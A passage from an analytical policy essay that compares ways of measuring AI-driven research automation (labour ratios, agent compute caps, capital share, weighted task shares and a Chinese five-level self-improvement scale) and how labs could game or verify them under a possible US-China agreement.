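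However, a fall in headcount is hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that funding, the job market or a change of strategy could also cause one. Headcount may even rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while they do the tasks that AI can't. It could therefore stay high until AI can do the last of those tasks, when a warning would come too late.

When staff numbers fall, the labour ratio rises even if the agents do no more work. In a survey of 101 people that The Rundown AI describes, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If Lab A cut its staff by 40% and its agents did the same amount of work, its ratio would rise from 6 to 10. The same cut would raise Lab B's ratio to 6.7.

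A threshold would give laboratories a reason to avoid such cuts or hide them. Lab A could keep paying people whose work agents had taken over. It could also reclassify 1,000 product engineers as researchers, which would lower its ratio from 6 to 4. The exclusions that Chan and colleagues propose would rule out this reclassification, but no clear line separates research from the infrastructure that supports it. To check the count, a foreign inspector would need to know what individual employees do, which is a lot to ask of either country.

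For now, companies have an incentive to report a high ratio. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay for business customers about how much more work AI makes worth doing, and a high number helps to sell the product.

### Are the ratios already too inflated?

Pistillo and colleagues think that such ratios are losing their meaning, because AI works so fast, and companies use so much of it, that any proportion between human and AI labour will "likely be bloated". Their example is OpenAI's work on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write). A person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through them.

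Measured in the labour ratio's units, the project took 110,000 agent-workdays. If Lab A ran a project of that size on top of its usual work, its ratio would jump from 6 to 21 for almost four days and then drop back. Averaged over a year, the ratio would barely rise above 6, so an agreement would have to set an averaging period as well as a threshold. Lab B couldn't produce such a spike, because its entire research compute supports only 10,000 agent-workdays a day, a third of what the project would require each day.

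The objection is strongest when the ratio is used to measure human control. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If they handed those decisions to agents but kept their jobs, the ratio would not change. It would also stay at 6 if Lab A's 2,000 researchers stopped working but remained on the payroll. Pistillo and colleagues would rather track who reviews the agents' work and who makes the important decisions.

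The ratio is easier to defend as a measure of scale if a government mainly fears thousands of agents working on a rival's next model. Even then, dividing by headcount is hard to justify. Under a threshold of 10, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers could run 20,000 agent-workdays a day, while one with 300 could run only 3,000, although the larger fleet is more likely to alarm a rival.

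## Do compute-based measures penalise the country with more compute?

A limit on computing power avoids the headcount problem because it applies to the chips that run a laboratory's agents, regardless of how many people the laboratory employs. Such a limit does not necessarily hurt the country with more chips. The effect depends on whether it applies to agent compute, the agent compute share or the capital share.

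Agent compute is the amount of research compute that AI-driven research uses. The agent compute share expresses the same amount as a percentage:

agent compute share = (agent compute / research compute) × 100

The capital share concerns money instead:

capital share = (spending on research compute / all research and development spending) × 100

"All spending" here means salaries, compute and other costs. The formula comes from Chan and colleagues, whose thirteenth metric is the capital share. One can calculate agent compute and its share from their twelfth metric, which divides a company's compute among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference. Inference means running a model to get output, and internal inference includes running the company's own coding and research agents.

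| Measure | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compute | 12 units | 1.2 units |
| Agent compute share | 12% | 12% |
| Capital share | 83% | 94% |

The 12% figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that between 13 and 20 July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of research compute and safety work about 6%.

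These figures cover one week at one company. Compute is also an imperfect guide to effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Similarly, an agent may use far less compute to think of a good experiment than the experiment itself uses.

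### A cap on agent compute

A cap on agents' compute penalises the side with more compute, which crosses the cap first and has more to give up. A cap of 5 units would force Lab A to cut its agents' compute by 58%, from 12 units to 5. Lab B could grow about fourfold from 1.2 units before the cap affected it. At the cap, each laboratory would run 5,000 agent-workdays a day.

The penalty is smaller than it looks, because Lab A keeps its chips. It could move the 7 units above the cap to experiments, which would give it 95 units for everything except agents. If Lab B increased its agent compute to the cap, it would have 5 units left for everything else. Lab A would lose its lead in agents, but its lead in the remaining research compute would grow from tenfold to nineteenfold.

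How much research Lab A would lose depends on what its agents are worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour includes both people and agents, and research compute in this example means only the compute left over for experiments and training. The cap slows Lab A's progress by 29% if an agent-workday is worth a full human workday, and by 10% if it is worth a tenth of one. Even if Lab B moved up to the cap, Lab A would still progress 4.4 times as fast as Lab B in the first case and 7 times as fast in the second, compared with 9.6 and 8.6 times as fast without the cap.

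Tadepalli favours rules that restrict all research compute. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because better AI gives a company a strong reason to add research compute, which also speeds up research. A cap of 50 units on all research compute would not affect Lab B, but in Greenblatt's model it would slow Lab A by 35% to 46%, assuming Lab A still gave 12% to agents. American negotiators would therefore have much more to fear from a cap on all research compute than from one on agents.

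A fixed compute cap also loosens as efficiency improves. If efficiency gains tripled the number of agent-workdays per unit of compute in a year, 5 units would support 15,000 agent-workdays, more than Lab A runs today on 12 units. The two governments would have to lower the cap regularly or count agents' output instead of chips.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to each company or to each country. If it applies to each company, Lab A could split into three companies and keep all 12 units. A country with twenty laboratories could also run far more agents than a country with three, if it had enough chips. The crowded Chinese market that DeepSeek's founder complained about would then be an advantage. A national cap would close this loophole, but each government would have to divide its allowance among competing companies.

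### A cap on the agent compute share

A 15% cap on the agent compute share would let Lab A use 15 units for agents and Lab B 1.5. Both could increase their agents' compute by a quarter, so the rule formally treats them alike. But it also preserves Lab A's tenfold advantage, which may be what worries Lab B's country.

Lab A's advantage could grow. If it doubled its research compute to 200 units, its allowance would rise to 30. The same rule would apply to Lab B, but Lab B would gain little from it if it couldn't get more chips.

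EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents as one possible use of its measurements. Anthropic was writing about the pace of AI development in general, not a deal with China, but a cap on that share would leave an American lead in compute intact.

The result also depends on whether the metric measures agents' share of research compute or of all compute. Suppose Lab A has 200 units of compute and uses half for research, while Lab B has 40 and uses a quarter. If agents take 12% of research compute at both labs, they take 6% of all compute at Lab A and 3% at Lab B. If Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects, as Lin Junyang of Alibaba has said, they would do better under a cap on agents' share of all compute than under one on their share of research compute.

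*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would mainly limit the share of a company's total compute used to make AI more capable. This covers experiments, data generation and training, as well as the agents that support this work. In the paper's illustration of a slowdown, this share falls from about two-thirds to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. IFP, an American think tank, similarly proposes that if automated research passes a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to shift compute and staff towards spreading existing AI or making research automation safer.

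A company loses less by moving compute from research to serving customers if those customers pay well. American companies have far higher AI revenue, so they could earn more from those chips. Chinese companies may already have less research compute, and each unit is harder for them to replace. An equal percentage cut in research compute could therefore hurt Chinese companies more, even though American companies would give up many more chips.

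### The capital share

Lab A spends $10 billion of its $12 billion total on compute, so its capital share is 83%. Lab B spends $1.5 billion of $1.59 billion, or 94%. Lab B would therefore exceed a 90% threshold with a tenth of Lab A's compute, while Lab A would not.

The whole gap comes from salaries. Both laboratories spend $5 million a year on compute for each researcher, because Lab B's higher prices exactly offset its smaller amount of compute per person. But Lab A pays each researcher $1 million, while Lab B pays $0.3 million. If Lab B also paid $1 million, its capital share would be 83% too. It could get below the 90% threshold by raising average pay to about $560,000, without changing its research.

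The result depends little on agents. If Lab A turned off all its agents and used their chips for experiments, its capital share would stay at 83%. Chan and colleagues note that a rising capital share could reflect automation, but also larger training runs, a change in chip prices or waste. They suggest considering capital share alongside the distribution of compute, which would at least separate spending on training from spending on inference.

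Published accounts give a rough idea of real capital shares. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute cost more than everything else combined at Anthropic and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. That comparison includes compute for serving customers, so it overstates the capital share of research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which leaves $2.9 billion. If all of that went to research staff and other research costs, the capital share of research was 59%. If only half did, the share was 74%.

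The capital share has probably risen since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If Lab A's compute bill quadrupled while its payroll doubled, its capital share would rise from 83% to 91% in a year. Lab A would then exceed a 90% threshold because of its spending on compute, even if it had no agents.

### Why the capital share can favour either side

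Salaries and chip prices also affect how many people and chips a laboratory chooses to have. Where researchers are expensive, a laboratory might buy more chips and hire fewer people. Whether that raises or lowers its capital share depends on how easily chips can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *s*.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that *s* is constant and that each laboratory picks the cheapest mix of compute and people for the amount of research it wants. It follows that

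compute per researcher = *a* × (salary / price of compute)^*s*,

where *a* is a constant. If *s* is 2, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute raises compute per researcher by about 2%.

A little rearranging gives the effect on spending. The ratio of salary to the price of compute is proportional to compute per researcher to the power 1/*s*. Dividing compute per researcher by that price ratio gives compute spending per dollar of salaries, so

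compute spending / labour spending = *b* × (compute per researcher)^((*s* − 1)/*s*),

where *b* is another constant. Lab A has 1.5 times as much compute per researcher as Lab B. The table shows what that would mean for different values of *s* if both laboratories had the same constants and chose their mix freely.

| *s* | Exponent | Lab A's ratio of compute to labour spending, as a multiple of Lab B's |
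|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 0.30 |

When *s* is above 1, a laboratory facing high salaries replaces enough people with chips that compute takes a larger share of its budget. The laboratory with more compute per researcher then has the higher capital share and crosses a threshold first. When *s* is exactly 1, the two laboratories have the same capital share, whatever prices they face. When *s* is below 1, chips are a poor replacement for people, so a laboratory facing high salaries keeps most of its staff and spends a larger share of its budget on payroll. The laboratory with less compute per researcher then crosses first.

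The invented figures correspond to the bottom row. Lab A's researchers cost five times as much as Lab B's relative to the price of compute, but each has only 1.5 times as much compute, which implies an *s* of about 0.25. If *s* were 2.58, Lab A would have more than sixty times as much compute per researcher as Lab B at those prices. The finding that the capital share penalises Lab B therefore depends on the invented figures.

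### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *s* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got two contradictory answers.

Their basic model gives an *s* of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily be substituted for each other. The price of compute fell steeply relative to salaries, and laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee.

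Their alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its leading models. Each such experiment needed more compute as models grew, so its price rose faster than salaries. This version gives an *s* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

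In the alternative model, a low *s* doesn't necessarily penalise Lab B, because the spending formula depends on experiments per researcher. If Lab A's training runs are ten times as large as Lab B's, the two laboratories can run the same number of near-frontier experiments, and Lab B has 6.7 times as many per researcher. With *s* below 1, Lab A would then have the higher capital share. Which lab is penalised therefore depends on both *s* and the definition of an experiment.

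The available data are not enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data, tests and models they never release. That finding makes a fixed ratio of one to three look doubtful, although the two studies may differ in what they count as training.

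Later work has mostly assumed a value for *s* instead of estimating one. Greenblatt's model, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, assumes that *s* equals 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, which would put *s* below 1, but leaves the question to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, lists the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and agents as one of the biggest unknowns and asks AI companies to publish it.

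Agents make the old estimates harder to apply. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, an assumption they consider borderline for 2024. An agent does a researcher's work but appears in the accounts as compute, so it belongs on both sides of their formula. At best, the elasticity describes how much two laboratories' capital shares would differ before either used any agents, and that difference alone could put one of them over a threshold that applies to both.

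### When chips are rationed

The formula also assumes that a laboratory can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. Chinese laboratories often can't, because of American export controls.

Suppose a laboratory with unrestricted access to compute spends $5 on it for every $1 on salaries, a capital share of 83%. Export controls then halve the compute it can get, while its staff and their pay stay the same. The effect of this shortage on the capital share depends on the price the laboratory pays for the remaining compute. At the old price, its compute bill halves and its capital share falls to 71%. If smugglers or middlemen charge double, its compute bill is unchanged and the share stays at 83%. At triple the price, the share rises to 88%.

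Economists would fix the formula by replacing the invoice price of compute with a shadow price, meaning what one more unit would be worth to the laboratory. If the laboratory cannot buy as much compute as it wants, the shadow price is higher than the invoice price, but it does not appear in the laboratory's accounts.

Rationing may also have affected Whitfill and Wu's estimates, since DeepSeek is one of the four companies in their data. They acknowledge that Nvidia's dominance makes the chip market uncompetitive even without rationing. Fast-growing American laboratories might be unable to hire researchers as quickly as they would like, so their spending may not reflect their preferred mix of researchers and compute either.

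### What counts as compute, and what it costs

The recorded cost of compute depends on whether a laboratory owns its chips or rents them. A rental fee includes the cloud company's electricity, staff and profit, while the yearly cost of owned chips depends on how many years the owner spreads the purchase price over. A laboratory inside a large technology company may pay an internal price that its parent can set almost freely. Counting the chips in use, whoever owns them, would avoid these differences for agent compute and its share, but the capital share cannot be calculated without a price.

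Subsidies distort that price further. If a provincial government paid half of Lab B's compute bill, the laboratory's own compute spending would fall to $750 million and its capital share from 94% to 89%. It would then be below a 90% threshold, even though its chips, people and agents had not changed. A state laboratory that received its compute free would have a capital share of zero. An agreement could value subsidised compute at a market price, but Chinese laboratories pay different prices for legal, rented and smuggled chips.

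How pay is counted matters just as much. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, and Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up only 40% of total compensation. If Lab A's accounts recorded only salaries, its labour costs would fall from $2 billion to $800 million and its capital share would rise from 83% to 93%.

A cap on agent compute doesn't depend on prices, but it needs a way to compare different chips. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios. The two countries could end up negotiating over those ratios. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but has only about twice the memory speed, which often matters more for running agents. If the common unit counted calculations, a laboratory with Huawei chips could run roughly three times as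 many agents under the same cap as a laboratory with Nvidia chips. The United States would probably object to that unit, and China would probably object to one based on memory speed.

It is also hard to separate the compute used by agents from the compute used for training. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model practises tasks. Dean and Larsen classify these practice runs as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. If practice runs took 30 of Lab A's units, its internal inference would be 42% of research compute instead of 12%. A stricter definition would exclude practice runs, but then a laboratory could give its agents real research problems, call the work training and keep the results.

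The agent compute share also depends on whether it includes the experiments that agents launch. Lab A's agents use 12 units to run. If they also started half of the work on the other 88 units, the share would be 12% without those experiments and 56% with them. The narrow definition measures how much AI labour there is, while the broad one is closer to measuring how much of the research AI controls.

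### Who could check the figures?

Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can estimate training compute, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training duration for several of their largest models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the total compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and inference. All five are American, so this measure exposes the United States more than China. None of these estimates separates the compute used to run agents from the compute used for experiments.

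That requires a laboratory's internal records. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the owner, chip type and running time of every job on their chips, plus the code and data for research jobs. The logs would also link each agent to the work it started, so that agent compute could be measured under the broad definition. AI systems and people would classify the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

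Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies could use unlogged outside compute or mislabel capability research. They think further safeguards could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a laboratory's compute, the uncertainty at Lab A would be at least 6 units, which is more than the 5-unit cap and five times what Lab B's agents use. A percentage error that seems tolerable within one country could therefore hide many agents from a rival with less compute.

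Access is a problem even between friendly organisations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors make faster progress. It also plans to host evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor metrics such as its compute allocation. But a Chinese inspector would have to report to a government that wants its own AI developers to catch up, so the reason for redacting evidence would be much stronger.

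Chinese laboratories would have their own reasons to refuse to disclose how they use compute. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively the company uses them. If a laboratory had smuggled chips, disclosure could also reveal evidence of export violations. Publishing only the share of compute used by agents would hide the total, but an inspector would need the total to verify the share. Otherwise, a laboratory could declare only its legal chips and run its agents on undeclared ones.

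Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect compute and spending figures confidentially and publish only industry-wide totals. If two rival countries shared only these totals, they would protect individual companies but hide whether a single laboratory had automated far more than the others.

The capital share would be the easiest to check, since companies already track research spending for budgets and tax. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, so Epoch AI could use official documents for both. Its figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending came from press reports. Auditors could verify a capital share without seeing any code, but they would learn very little about how much of the research AI was doing.

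## Why can equal automation produce different task shares?

A task share is the percentage of research work, by some weighting, that AI leads or does alone. The capital share does not measure this. Two laboratories can have very different task shares because of the weighting, even if AI does the same kinds of work at both.

### Sixty tasks and six levels

Calculating a task share requires a list of tasks. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to use here, with items such as analysing problems to find solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more specific list of over sixty tasks at companies that build frontier AI.

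The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on and where to put resources, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Each phase is subdivided. The running phase, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers reliable.

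Epoch AI then rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Anthropic uses the same scale and labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking things up |
| AL2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
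| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that a list of what human researchers do could miss AI systems that make progress in other ways. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems that can share their findings directly might never need to write a summary memo.

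### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its own July 2026 records, including Slack messages and other documents. It organised the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how the work in these categories gets done and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

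By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

If AL3 counted towards the task share, Anthropic's figure would rise from 26% to over 90%. A negotiator could gain far more by moving the qualifying level one step than by bargaining over the threshold. This difference also makes other companies' figures, such as MiniMax's 30–50%, hard to compare with Anthropic's unless those companies specify a level.

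The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also blurry. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. One short correction could count as supervision, which fits AL4, or as close direction, which fits AL3. A laboratory that wanted a lower task share could tell its engineers to split each request into smaller pieces and assemble the results themselves.

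The records may also bias the result. A discussion on Slack leaves text to sample, but a decision made over lunch does not. If judgement happens mostly in conversation and coding mostly in writing, the sample will overrepresent coding and the task share will be too high. This bias would be worse at a small laboratory where everyone sits in the same room.

Surveying staff would avoid that problem but create others. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of AI use among its staff provided little evidence about overall risk. METR cited the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic had framed them, and its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Ratings drawn from work records are probably better, despite their biases.

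### What OpenAI's breakdown measures

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list differently, sorting the tokens its coding agents produce by type of work. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the output.

These figures show what OpenAI's agents spend their effort on, not what share of OpenAI's work they do. Agents that wrote 60% of their tokens as code could be writing nearly all of OpenAI's code or only a small part of it. Token counts also give little weight to decisions, because an agent might need thousands of lines to build an experiment but only one to approve a training run that costs millions of dollars. OpenAI's statement that its staff still set research priorities is better evidence of who makes decisions.

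### Two laboratories, the same automation

Suppose AI leads all building and running at Labs A and B, while people lead everything else. Lab A develops many of its own methods, while Lab B mostly reproduces published ones and so spends less time deciding and designing. The table breaks down every 100 hours of research work at each lab.

| Phase | Lab A | Lab B | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 15 | 5 | People |
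| Design | 20 | 10 | People |
| Build | 25 | 40 | AI |
| Run | 15 | 25 | AI |
| Analyse | 15 | 15 | People |
| Communicate | 10 | 5 | People |
| **Task share by hours** | **40%** | **65%** | |

The calculation is a weighted sum:

task share = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₆*a*₆

Here *w* is a phase's share of the hours and *a* is the fraction of that phase that AI leads. Both laboratories have the same values of *a*, so the 25-point gap comes entirely from *w*. Only Lab B crosses a 50% threshold. If each phase counts equally, both laboratories get 33%, because AI leads two of the six phases at each.

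The gap would reverse if AI took over the phases in a different order. If it led only deciding and designing, Lab A's task share would be 35% and Lab B's 15%. Based on OpenAI's figures, AI will probably take over planning late, so for now a task share by hours is likely to penalise whichever side does more routine work. The difference should shrink near full automation, with shares of 75% for Lab A and 90% for Lab B once AI led everything except deciding and communicating.

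Lab B's 65% does reflect a real difference, though, because AI would speed up its current work more. By Amdahl's law, if AI did the two phases it handles a hundred times faster than people, Lab A's research would go about 1.7 times faster and Lab B's about 2.8 times. But Lab B is reproducing other people's methods, and it can't do that faster than others publish them, so a rival that fears a runaway lead has more reason to worry about Lab A.

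Counting phases equally also has a weakness, because the result depends on how the work is divided into phases. If negotiators split building into code and datasets, AI would lead three phases out of seven and both laboratories would rise to 43%. Epoch AI split tasks whose parts might be automated at very different times, and went into more detail on tasks that need research judgement because people disagree about those. That makes sense for forecasting, but in an equal count of tasks it would give judgement extra weight and lower everyone's task share.

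Negotiators could instead apply one set of hours to every laboratory, much as a price index uses one basket of goods for every household. Using the average of the two laboratories' hours would give both a task share of 52.5%. The negotiators would still have to agree on whose hours went into the average.

Any weighting by hours also has to use the time the work would take without AI. Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers spend their time, but those records include only the human hours that remain. Suppose AI cut the human time spent on building and running by 80%. Lab A's researchers would then spend 8 hours on those phases instead of 40, and the phases would make up 12% of the lab's remaining human hours. Lab B's figure would fall from 65% to 27%. Weighting by remaining hours would therefore lower the task share as automation increased.

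### How a laboratory's organisation changes the figure

Lab B's reliance on published methods is the largest source of bias in the example, and there is some evidence that AI is particularly good at reproducing published work. Anthropic reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results using its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a method without the paper's code is harder, so these scores may somewhat overstate AI's ability to reproduce published methods.

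It is less clear that Chinese laboratories divide their hours among tasks as Lab B does. Lin Junyang's remark that Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects is some evidence that they do, but it concerns chips rather than people's time. Chinese companies also publish many of their models and methods, which American laboratories can study without revealing their own. An American start-up that fine-tunes a Chinese model could have a more extreme version of Lab B's profile.

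Outsourcing data work can raise or lower a lab's task share, depending on whether people or AI did the work. Epoch AI's list puts datasets under building, which would include the labelling that reportedly occupies half of DeepSeek's core researchers. If 20 of Lab B's 40 building hours were labelling done by people, its task share would be 45% instead of 65%. Handing that labelling to a contractor would remove those 20 hours from the total and raise the share to 56%. If AI had led the labelling, outsourcing it would have lowered the share from 65% to 56%.

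Infrastructure raises a similar problem. At OpenAI, which counts infrastructure staff as researchers, agents have taken over some of the help they used to give. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. At a laboratory inside a large technology company, such as Google DeepMind or Alibaba's Qwen team, the parent company can do some of the infrastructure work. If a parent took over all of Lab A's running, the laboratory's task share would drop from 40% to 29%, although AI would be doing as much as before.

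Small, flat teams probably get higher task shares, because they spend less time on meetings and approvals. If Lab A halved the hours it spends deciding and communicating, its share would rise to 46%. In MiniMax's workflow, a single researcher works with an agent, while OpenAI's research organisation includes project managers. These facts don't show how many layers of management either company has, so saying that Chinese laboratories are generally flatter would be a guess.

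Universities and state laboratories make it harder to decide whose work to count. For example, ByteDance worked with Tsinghua University on its kernel-writing agent. If Lab B left all of its design to a university, its task share would rise from 65% to 72%. A government laboratory that designed methods for twenty companies would raise the task share of all twenty while its own stayed low. A national total would include the outside design hours left out of company figures, but it would also include academic projects unrelated to frontier models.

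In these examples, reorganising a laboratory changes its task share by 6 to 11 percentage points without changing what AI does. To account for this, an inspector would need an organisation chart and the contractors' invoices as well as the work records. Toner and colleagues write that public evidence about research automation is currently "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

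### Could Beijing accept ratings by an American model?

The Chinese government would have good reason to refuse an index in which Claude does the rating. Claude runs on American companies' computers, and to rate a Chinese laboratory it would have to read thousands of the laboratory's internal messages and documents. Anthropic would presumably refuse to show its own records to a model on Alibaba's servers for the same reason.

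Distrust of the company is another obstacle. 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that American laboratories' safety warnings serve their commercial interests. It says only the leading companies can afford audits, which keeps competitors out. Readers who agree would see an American index as one more barrier, especially since Anthropic's chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown.

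Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and doesn't present the index as ready for such a use. It acknowledges that comparisons between laboratories still need a common method and independent verification. But the outside evaluators it plans to host may not resolve this. METR found in October that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A more acceptable arrangement might use two models, one from each country, running on the inspected laboratory's own computers. Chinese companies release many models that anyone can download, so an American laboratory could run one without sending its records abroad. Anthropic could let a Chinese laboratory run Claude locally, at the risk of theft, or the United States could supply a weaker model with downloadable weights. Both sides would also have to keep using the same model versions, because a new version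 could rate the same research differently and change the task share.

The two models would disagree about whether AI led some tasks. If they disagreed on 78 of Anthropic's 378 specific categories, and each category counted equally, the uncertainty would be about 21 percentage points, nearly as large as the 26% figure. People from both countries would have to settle the disputed cases, and if the threshold were near the disputed range, the result would depend more on their decisions than on the models.

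### The Chinese five-level scale

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published a different scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They include people from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* attributes their interest in self-improvement partly to the rising cost of developing models, a pressing concern where chips are scarce.

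Epoch AI's levels describe how much of a task AI does, while the Chinese levels, L1 to L5, describe what AI gets to decide about its own improvement. The two scales don't convert directly, but the Chinese levels correspond roughly to AI leading particular phases on Epoch AI's list. The right-hand column below is inferred from the two sets of definitions.

| Level | What AI controls | Nearest equivalent on Epoch AI's list |
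|---|---|---|
| L1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | AI leads building and running |
| L2 | Finding weaknesses and choosing how to fix them | AI also leads analysis and design |
| L3 | What the model learns next | AI also leads decisions about training data |
| L4 | How the model adapts after release | No close equivalent, though serving and analysing deployed models overlap with it |
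| L5 | The improvement process itself | AI leads decisions about how to do research |

Lab A and Lab B would both be at L1 on the Chinese scale, because people at both still find the weaknesses and design the fixes. The scale therefore removes the bias that comes from dividing hours differently. It is also much coarser, since both labs could automate the rest of their communication and remain at L1.

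The top levels of the two scales are easy to confuse. At L5 on the Chinese scale, people can still set objectives, protect the tests, grant resources and veto releases. AI work that a person supervises and approves is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a system could reach L5 without reaching AL5. An agent that restarts crashed training runs overnight with no human help is at AL5 for that task, but only at L1 because it is carrying out a plan that people made. If two governments agreed to a limit at "level 5", but one meant the Chinese scale and the other meant Epoch AI's, they would have agreed to different limits.

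The Chinese scale also gives little information about size. The Chinese paper classified 491 existing papers and put 75.4% at L1 or L2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at L5. A rule against any L5 system would already cover the experiments in those 29 papers, even though lasting gains from one model generation to the next remain an unsolved problem. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains the Chinese paper's distinction between "structural L5" and "effective L5". Structural L5 means that AI changes the improvement mechanism and its successors inherit and reuse the change. Effective L5 also requires evidence from independent assessment that the successors are better on comparable budgets. Effective L5 would be a more sensible threshold, but inspectors could confirm it only after a better successor existed.

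Developers can already grade themselves on the scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, places its own system at the first three levels and doesn't claim the fifth. The system improves only the skills stored around its underlying model, which never changes. An agreement about AI research would have to specify whether such systems count, since MiniMax's M2.7 also used its hundred rounds to improve the software around a model.

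Another Chinese proposal is closer to Epoch AI's approach. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay from the newspaper Economic Observer, proposes five regulatory tiers. The first, ordinary research assistance, would need no special rules. In the second, AI that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation, with logs kept. In the third, AI that proposes its own hypotheses would be subject to resource limits and compulsory outside testing. In the fourth, where AI does most of the research and development, the developer would need a special licence and continuous audits. The fifth, complete self-improvement, would require joint international evaluation, and unsupervised development would in principle be ruled out.

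The fourth tier is effectively a task-share threshold, and the meaning of "most" depends on how tasks are weighted. If it means more than half of the hours, Lab B, at 65%, needs a licence and Lab A, at 40%, doesn't. If it means more than half of the phases, neither lab needs one.

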